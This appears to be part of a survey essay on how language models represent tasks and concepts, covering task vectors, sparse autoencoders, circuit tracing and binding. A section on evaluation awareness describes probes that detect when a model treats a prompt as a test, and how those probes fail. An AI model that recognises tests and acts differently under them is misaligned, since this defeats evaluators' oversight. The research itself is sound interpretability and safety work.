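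The claim that the vector acts like one example also understates its effect. In Llama 13B, accuracy over all the tasks averaged 72.3% with task vectors and no examples, and 72.9% with two real examples. When Dong and colleagues inserted a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples, accuracy averaged 85.6%, only slightly above the 84.7% for one vector at the last arrow. With no vector, it averaged 81.5%. The two-way tasks remained the hardest even with several vectors.

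Other evidence from real models fits the idea of a blend. Dong and colleagues traced which positions influenced the answer and found that, just before the layer where insertion worked best, the final arrow collected information from all the example answers. Changing a later example altered the vector more than changing an earlier one.

The checklist entry for a task seems to exist only where the model is about to answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted vectors from the colons before each answer and from other positions in the prompt. In Qwen3 models, almost all the effective function vectors came from the colons. In Gemma 3 models, function vectors have not yet made the model perform the task without examples, so the method doesn't transfer to every model.

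### Different vectors for the same task

If "task: opposites" were a single entry in the checklist, its vector should be much the same however the prompt presents the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept separately from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so by the arithmetic in the first section, a reading along one would reveal almost nothing about the other.

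This is consistent with the success of Todd and colleagues in other contexts. When they tried GPT-J's vectors in 20 other prompt layouts, accuracy without examples averaged 40.0% and varied widely between layouts. But those layouts changed only the introductory text and the separators, while a multiple-choice question requires a different kind of answer. A vector that triggers "write the opposite" may not help much when the correct output is the letter B.

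Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output depends on the concept regardless of format or language. The heads they found were in similar layers to the function-vector heads but were mostly different ones, and the vectors built from them were more stable. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another group, "lexical task heads", which also produce task representations. In Llama 3.1 8B, these hardly overlap with the 20 strongest function-vector heads.

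A model may use different attention heads to represent what the task is about and what kind of output to produce. A researcher who finds a vector for one of these and labels it "task type" could easily miss the other.

### Detecting a task and executing it

A task vector is also too coarse to show how the model gets from the examples to the answer. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) split task vectors from the 18-layer Gemma-1 2B into separate features using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

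Applying the method directly to task vectors gave more than ten features per vector, most of them irrelevant. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength of each feature to keep the vector effective at producing the task, while penalizing the total strength. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the features while preserving the vectors' effect.

Many of the remaining features, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, were active just before the model had to perform the task. In "hot and cold", the feature for opposites was active on "and", before "cold" appeared. In prompts with examples, 89.8% of these features' activity fell on the arrows.

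They also found task-detection features, which become active once an example is complete. These had 96.8% of their activity on the answers and none on the arrows. For the prompt about opposites, the two kinds divide the work like this:

| Position | Feature | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| "cold" in "hot → cold" | detection, best inserted at layer 11 | an opposite has just appeared |
| the arrow after "fast" | execution, best inserted at layer 12 | an opposite should come next |

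To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while holding the attention weights fixed, so that each head still read from the same positions. For most tasks, this made the matching execution features much weaker. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, turning present-tense verbs into "-ing" forms and naming a person's profession.

This is good evidence that the model builds one entry out of another, as the ascent claim requires. But detection and execution are about equally abstract. They differ in where they occur and what they are for, so "task type" needs at least two entries at different positions.

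Inserting the strongest execution feature for a task usually improved that task and few others. Translation was the main exception, because several translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another one to specify the language. This is how a checklist of independent entries should work, with "translate" on one line and "French" on another. However, the adjustment procedure chose features for their effect on the task, so these effects are expected. The features' behaviour in ordinary text is more convincing evidence because the procedure didn't optimise it.

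The full mechanism includes more than these pairs. About 500 features, each tied to a type of position, were needed to preserve 60% of the model's performance on average, counting only layers 10 to 17. Removing a few features did little damage, and the model lost the ability to do a task only after several hundred were removed.

### Several tasks at once

The examples in a prompt can fit more than one rule. "France → Paris", for instance, matches a country with both its capital and its largest city. A vector can contain several task directions at different strengths, whereas a list with one "task type" entry could record only one task.

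*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that language models can perform several in-context tasks in a single prediction. The paper calls this superposition, meaning that several tasks are active together, whether or not their directions overlap. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several execution and detection features compete within one prompt, although each feature remained specific to its task.

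Todd and colleagues tested whether tasks combine by ordinary addition. They used lists of countries and three function vectors: one for copying the first item, one for copying the last, and one for naming the capital of the first. If "which item" and "what to do with it" are separate entries, then

last item's capital = copy the last + first item's capital − copy the first

For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined vector should make the model answer "Paris", the capital of the last country. In GPT-J, it produced the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples and 15% for the function vector extracted from those examples. The same method failed for translating the last item into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for the examples. So some tasks break down into parts that a vector can store separately, but others apparently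 need their own representation.

For the single-strength claim, this means that a task entry is more often a graded amount than a yes or no. It is less helpful for the list claim, because it is unclear whether "last item's capital" counts as one entry or two.

### An unannounced change of rules

In the experiments so far, the task stays the same throughout the prompt. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a task whose rule changes without warning. The model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", chooses left or right, and learns whether it has won $25, $5 or nothing. At some point, all the correct responses reverse. A model that has memorised the response to each word separately must relearn all four, but a model that represents the current rule can reverse every answer after a single mistake.

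In some sessions, models from the Llama and Qwen families did the latter. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after the switch and recovered to about 80% on the next, which used a different word. The 80% figure is inflated because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for good performance on that trial.

They then tested whether a boundary that separates the two rules under some conditions also separates them under others, such as after a different response or reward. This is a stricter test of the independence claim than an ordinary probe. The boundary separated the rules under the other conditions better in sessions where the models inferred the switch than in sessions where they did not. The lower layers encoded which word had appeared, while the current rule was clearest in the middle-to-higher layers.

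Training the higher layers to separate the rule from the other variables made such sessions 2.7 times as common. This is evidence that the rule's representation plays a role, but the training also changed the weights and could have improved the models in other ways. A more direct test would be to replace the rule's representation in a model without this training, as researchers do with task vectors.

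### Does the text look like a test?

A model may also represent what kind of situation a text comes from, such as whether a prompt looks like a test of the model or a request from an ordinary user. Researchers have studied this distinction in detail.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted the average activation in ordinary contexts from the average in test contexts and used the difference as a probe. Six training datasets and 80 layers gave 480 probes, and the researchers kept the best one for each dataset. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grows with model size.

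The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probes scored above 0.7 in all six models. The models hardly ever mentioned being tested, and a prompt's probe score was only weakly related to whether they did. The two kinds of prompt were already separable in a base model, before any training as an assistant.

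The sources of the prompts can explain that last result. The test prompts came from sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, and the ordinary ones came from chat logs. Any model that has learned to predict text would distinguish the two, whether or not it represents the prompt as a test.

Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose in Llama 3.1 8B in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. She trained probes the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests of matching length, and then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The first row of the table is for probes trained the usual way, and the second is for probes trained on both formats for both purposes.

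| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual text from a test set | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format per purpose | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Both formats for both purposes | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The figures are the share of prompts the probe labelled as tests. The standard probe had learned to recognise a benchmark's layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on its labels, so it wasn't responding to style in general.

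Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction when the training data are balanced. I doubt it shows that much, because the casual test items are opening lines from recorded dialogues, and a single line contains little to mark it as part of a test. The probe may instead have recognised the source of each text, including the style of the model that did the rewriting. A fairer check would use datasets the probe had never seen.

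Results on new data are poor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict when a model would output a marker of test awareness. The best of its ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions made by subtracting averages, the earlier method, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but scored below chance on ordinary chats. These models probably have a feature for "looks like a benchmark", but the evidence for a general "this is a test" feature remains weak.

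### What the working layer leaves open

A transplanted task vector is less vulnerable to this kind of confusion. A probe for opposites could succeed by recognising the layout of the prompts, but inserting a representation of that layout wouldn't make a model answer "slow" to "fast" and "small" to "big". To produce the right answer for each new word, the later layers must use information about the task from the vector. Even a highly accurate probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

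The transplant shows that later layers can use the vector, but not that they depend on it when the prompt contains examples. The test with conflicting tasks suggests that they mostly do. But Gemma lost a task only after several hundred features were removed, so it probably has other ways to perform the task. Whether a model uses a representation may also depend on the question. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed a model's answers about a passage but not the language in which it continued.

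The choice of layer is harder to interpret because the two founding studies varied different things. Hendel and colleagues took the vector from a layer and inserted it at the same layer. If that fails at layer 3, the attention heads may not have collected the task information yet, or the vector may contain it in a form that the next layers can't use. Their curve peaks in the middle layers, but it reflects both whether the task vector has formed and whether later layers can use it.

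A function vector is the same wherever the researcher inserts it, so changes in its effect must come from the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues found that the effect fell sharply when they inserted the vector in late layers. They infer that the vector triggers further computation, for which too few layers remain by then. If it directly raised the scores of suitable words, adding it near the end should still work.

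That explains why late insertion fails, but not when the model normally uses the task representation. The layers that read it might form a narrow band just after the best insertion point. They might also extend over much of the model, in which case late insertion fails because it misses the first of them. The best insertion layer also varies. Researchers used layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, where they added sums of head outputs, and layer 12 of 18 in Gemma-1 2B, where they used averages of the whole residual stream. Because both the model and the method differed, we can't tell which one caused the difference in layer.

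## Finding features without labels

Researchers who train a probe or transplant a task vector have to decide in advance what to look for, and a lens can only show concepts that have a word in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder avoids both limits. It is a small network trained on millions or billions of activations, with no information about the texts that produced them. It learns a "dictionary" of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. If a model's representations work like a checklist of features, this ought to be the most direct way to recover the list.

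### Rebuilding an activation

The encoder takes an activation *x* and calculates how strongly each entry *i* of the dictionary is present:

strength of *i* = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder adds up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector *c*:

rebuilt *x* = *c* + sum of (strength of *i* × *d*ᵢ)

Training adjusts the input patterns *w*, the directions *d* and the constants to make this loss as small as possible on average:

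loss = squared distance between *x* and rebuilt *x* + λ × sum of the strengths

The last term is the sparsity penalty. Without it, the dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each number in the vector one entry for its positive part and one for its negative part, and researchers would learn nothing. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers, because superposition lets a model store more features than dimensions.

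This example uses the invented activation for the Spanish question in the first section, (0.4, 2.2, 3.0), and a dictionary with four entries. To keep the arithmetic short, each entry's input pattern is the same as its direction, every *b* is −0.1, and *c* is zero.

| Entry | Direction | Dot product with *x* | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| question | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
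| statement | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| travel | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The decoder returns (0.42, 2.06, 2.90), with a squared error of 0.03. The strengths add up to 5.7, so if λ is 0.2 the loss is 0.03 + 1.14 = 1.17. With every *b* at zero, the decoder would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the loss would be higher, at 0.2 × 6.0 = 1.20, so training favors the slightly inaccurate reconstruction.

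*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several designs that avoid shrinking the strengths in this way. One of them, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation.

To turn off "question", a researcher can subtract 0.9 times the question direction from the original activation, *x*. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend applying only this difference, rather than setting the feature's strength to zero and giving the model the rebuilt vector. The rebuilt vector lacks everything the dictionary failed to capture, so the output might change for that reason alone.

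### Naming an entry

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. They chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful algorithms partly because the latter might recover features that the model itself could not access.

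Each entry starts out with a number but no description. To describe it, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect passages where the entry is strongly active. A person or another language model reads them and writes a description, such as "text in Arabic script". Someone then tests the description by using it to predict where the entry will be active in new passages. Bricken and colleagues also sampled passages where the entries were only weakly active, because many neurons that look consistent in their strongest examples respond to unrelated things at lower levels.

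Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one entry was active. That share rose from 25% where the entry was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. When the researchers set the entry to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so this effect is independent support for naming the entry after Arabic script. No single neuron matched the entry, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

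This was one of the easier cases, so one of the researchers also rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and a score above 8 meant the rater found the item quite easy to interpret. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

Putting the rebuilt activations into the model preserved 79% of the MLP's reduction in prediction loss. One of the largest dictionaries preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these percentages because each further gain may require more features than the last.

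In 2024 a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. The dictionaries included entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Many entries responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. When the team set an entry for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal strength, the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The team believed that even 34 million entries were orders of magnitude short of a complete set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reviews the study's results.

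### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists the features in an activation but doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. To study that computation, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features can therefore replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

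Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They used it to build a replacement model for each prompt. The transcoder's features replaced the MLPs, the attention patterns came from the original model, and error terms made up the remaining difference between the two models.

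From this replacement model they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the lines between them are causal effects. The direct effect of a feature on the score of an output token is

strength × (sum of the vectors the feature writes) · (the token's unembedding vector)

For example, a feature with strength 2 and a dot product of 1.5 raises the token's score by 3. The same calculation gives one feature's effect on another, with the receiving feature's input pattern in place of the unembedding vector. The researchers removed weak nodes and lines, and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

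One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group the researchers called "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. Both paths led to "say Austin" features. The model also had a shortcut that did not depend on working out the state.

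The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They suppressed a group of features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its normal strength.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
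| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The answer is "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be applied more strongly. As with the swap of "spider" for "ant", a later step in the computation used whichever entry the researchers supplied, which supports both ascent and use.

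The result also has limits. The researchers held the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts, so they treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. "Texas" in the graph is also a group of features rather than a single dictionary entry. The researchers chose the groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results, but they still had to decide which features to count as one item.

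Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they say their account covers only a small fraction of what the model does. In rhyming couplets, they found features for the planned last word in about half of the poems. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word. Success on a quarter of prompts is impressive for a large commercial model, but the model may work differently on the rest.

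Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a mechanism that researchers already largely understood. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and co-authors had identified MLP neurons that favour years after the one given and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features and reached a token accuracy of 59%. It produced clear features for large numbers, one of which also responded to a date in Roman numerals.

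But some of the strongest features did not adjust to the starting year as the neurons did. One promoted the ending "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from about 1706 to 1714, and promoted endings between 10 and roughly 30. Many such narrow features could together perform the same comparison as a few neurons. A description based on features and one based on neurons might then both predict the model's answer well, although they split the comparison into different parts.

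A successful edit can also work through a route that the model never uses by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and co-authors, which two numbers can illustrate. Suppose the first is 1 for Spanish and −1 for French, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71) by moving a Spanish text's vector along it until its reading matches a French text's. This lowers the reading from 0.71 to −0.71 and turns the vector (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because the second number is now −1, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model normally relies on this direction.

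### Coffee, coffins and simpler methods

Ronge and colleagues tested how reliable feature names and feature steering are in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature descriptions written by another language model.

Their first example, a layer 18 feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

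A layer 29 feature described as "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The description was wrong, even though the feature had a consistent effect. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Layer 18 alone had five features with descriptions that mentioned coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its description especially well, such as "WiFi" for the feature about café culture. The intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms, compared with one expected by chance.

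Steering was also hard to control. After "My favorite sport is", a small increase in a tennis feature changed the answer from baseball to soccer. Doubling the increase produced tennis, but the text soon moved on to other sports. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate. Some of the failures may come from the automatic descriptions rather than the dictionaries, but errors in the descriptions still matter because anyone who relies on the list has to read them.

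A fair way to test whether the features are useful is to compare them with simpler tools. On a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to make a version of Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same method with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

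How useful dictionary features appear for classification depends on the baseline. One study found that classifiers built on these features did better than classifiers that read the model's activation at the last token. But the features had been pooled over the text, so a single token was a rather weak baseline. When Kantamneni and co-authors compared such features with probes that could combine the original activations from all the tokens, much of the apparent advantage disappeared.

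The easiest way to steer a model is to put the request in the prompt, and a method that requires a dictionary of thousands or millions of entries should do better than that. Results so far are not encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Smith and colleagues, as evidence that sparse autoencoders underperform in practical applications.

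The case for a dictionary is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, because a simpler method that is better at finding known properties can still be no help in discovering new ones. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. One responded mainly to the letters and another to the digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. They are unlikely to have thought of training a probe for that distinction.

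### Features in a model that has learned nothing

If people can name an untrained model's features as easily as a trained model's, easy naming is poor evidence that a dictionary has found what a model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated its feature.

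In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. Both did far better than a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which scored close to chance. A random model that gives each token a fixed embedding still has a consistent signal for "nature" or "file", and its layers can carry that signal forward. A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing.

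In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models usually remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that average description scores do not measure how abstract the features are. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. They could make little sense of the resulting dictionary, apart from features for single tokens. The two findings are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also saw a larger difference between trained and random versions in their smaller models. Neither result affects the evidence from the intervention in the Dallas example, because a random model doesn't answer "Austin".

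Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Working mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they gave some dictionaries random directions that could never change, or random input patterns. In a third version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These are the paper's headline comparisons:

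| Test | Fully trained | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.79 figure comes from the version with movable directions, which is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training had a lot of room to improve on chance.

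Completely fixed directions did worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. But they matched the fully trained dictionary at recognising a concept from one feature, with a score of 0.70. Almost any concept will line up with some of the 73,728 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

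The tests have other problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the standard benchmarks on the same dictionaries with different random seeds. On the test of recognising a concept from one feature, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although averaging several runs would reduce the noise. In at least some settings, two other scores fell as the dictionaries received more training, so an unfinished dictionary would score higher than a finished one. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even that test separated versions of the same design poorly. Small reported improvements from one dictionary to the next may therefore be mostly noise.

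### How many correct lists?

The list claim requires a definite set of features. If sparse autoencoders recovered that set, a larger dictionary should add missing features and keep the existing ones unchanged, and two training runs should produce the same features.

Larger dictionaries also divide single features into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, the one with 4,096 had the three described above, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In another of their dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Ronge and colleagues report the same pattern from Templeton's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, where one feature for San Francisco became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 4 million and then 34 million entries.

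Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would list in full and a small one summarises. Such a summary can still be useful. But they found that features could both split and merge as the dictionary grew, so the entries don't form a simple tree with general features at the top.

Absorption, which Chanin and several co-authors studied in 2025, is a more serious problem for anyone who reads the entries one by one. It occurs when a specialised feature partly replaces a general one. The sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one property implies another. Suppose a model stores "animal" and "spider" as two directions at right angles, and a text about a spider has a strength of 1 on each. With separate entries, the strengths add up to 2. A single entry that points halfway between the directions can rebuild the same vector with a strength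 of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

The dictionary then has a "spider" entry that also contains "animal", and its general "animal" entry stays at zero for spiders. The information is still there, but anyone who looked only at the general entry would conclude that the model does not represent the spider as an animal. This counts against independence, because reading "animal" correctly now requires checking the entries for particular species.

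Longer training may make absorption worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one configuration of dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M had a measured absorption rate of 11% with a small amount of training data and 34% with a hundred times as much. Scores for descriptions and single-feature classification improved only slightly. These dictionaries had close to 2,000 features active at a time, far more than usual, so the percentages may not apply to sparser ones.

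The features from different training runs don't fully match either. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their transformer from different random starting weights, learned a separate dictionary for each, and matched every feature in one with the most similar feature in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and well-defined features such as Arabic script reached 0.91. But a correlation of 0.72 means the typical feature accounts for only about half the variation in its closest match.

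In 2025 Paulo and Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the method is sensitive to its random starting values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. However, two dictionaries may split the same features in different ways, a possibility Bricken and colleagues raise about their own mismatches. This would be consistent with a shared underlying structure, but it would not settle which entries belong on the list.

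In the same year, Leask and co-authors concluded more broadly that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis. A canonical unit is one that researchers could treat as the natural unit of the model's computation, whatever the size of their dictionary. The eleven San Francisco features are not obviously more canonical than the original one, and a dictionary with a billion entries might well divide them further.

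Dictionaries could disagree even if a correct list exists, because the method may fail to find it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave four autoencoder designs the right dictionary size and number of active entries. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance.

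When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher who saw only that figure would have no reason to prefer TopK.

Other artificial tests have gone better. Heap and colleagues found almost perfect recovery when the dictionary had enough entries and the sparsity penalty was in the right range. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it was allowed 50 active entries instead of 20. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, or whether its activations consist of separate features at all.

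Researchers have used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find many entries that help them predict or change a model's behaviour, including some that nobody had thought to look for. These methods have not yet provided evidence that there is one correct list. An intervention can support the claim that a model has an entry for Texas, but researchers choose the number of entries in a dictionary before training it.

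## Relations between things, and continuous quantities

"Ann has the red cup and Bob the blue one" and "Ann has the blue cup and Bob the red one" mention the same people and colours. A checklist with entries for "Ann", "Bob", "red", "blue" and "cup" would have all five ticked for both sentences, so later layers couldn't use it to work out who has the red cup. Researchers use the term "binding" for keeping track of what goes with what.

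### An old objection to neural networks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this difficulty part of a general argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbol system explains this easily, because it builds both sentences from the same parts in different places. A network that represents a sentence as a set of active features represents the parts but not their places. Giving each sentence its own feature would distinguish the two, but then a network could have the feature for one sentence and lack the feature for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with places built in would just be another way to run a symbol system.

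Paul Smolensky replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990) that a network can bind two vectors by multiplying them. It multiplies every number in Ann's vector by every number in the vector for her colour, does the same for Bob, and adds up the results. With Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), the two sentences give different vectors:

| Sentence | Ann × red | Ann × blue | Bob × red | Bob × blue |
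|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has the red cup, Bob the blue one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann has the blue cup, Bob the red one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann's two numbers are (1, 0) in the first row, the vector for red, and (0, 1) in the second, the vector for blue.

In this case, the products are four checklist entries such as "Ann has red". A flat list can express who has what, provided it has an entry for every possible pair. A thousand people and a thousand objects would need a million entries. Vectors that spread each person over many numbers also take a lot of space, because the product of two 64-number vectors has 4,096 numbers, enough to fill a stream of that width. Superposition could store a million pairs if few apply at a time, but computing them takes far more width than storing them.

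### Tags instead of pairs

A transformer has another option, because it keeps a separate vector at every token. "Ann" and "red" can stay in different places as long as something marks them as belonging together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such a mark in models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. In their main task, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each vector:

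activation at a name = vector for the name + name tag for pair *k*

activation at a country = vector for the country + country tag for pair *k*

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

They couldn't observe the tags directly, but they could estimate the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts with different names and countries. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags, so that Alice goes with Thailand. The table gives LLaMA 30B's accuracy, scored against the original text.

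| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second exchange cancels the first. If the changes had merely damaged the activations, two would have done more harm than one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

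The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other material. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. Guessing gives about 33%. Tags are common but not universal, since the researchers also describe a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism.

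These results fit the linear representation hypothesis well, since the tags are vectors that the model adds to the stream. But they fit the independence claim badly, because a tag at "Thailand" carries no information about Thailand by itself. It matters only because another token has a matching tag, so an observer has to compare the two positions to learn anything from it.

### Reading out who has what

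Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method that uses the tags to read whole statements. One ordinary probe finds the names in a text, and others find the countries, foods and occupations. The method then pairs each country, food or occupation with the name whose tag is most similar.

To compare the tags, they had to separate them from the rest of the activation. They took a text with two pairs and moved the tags to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between the two countries. Then they calculated which small changes to a name and a country would together restore the right answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the pairings.

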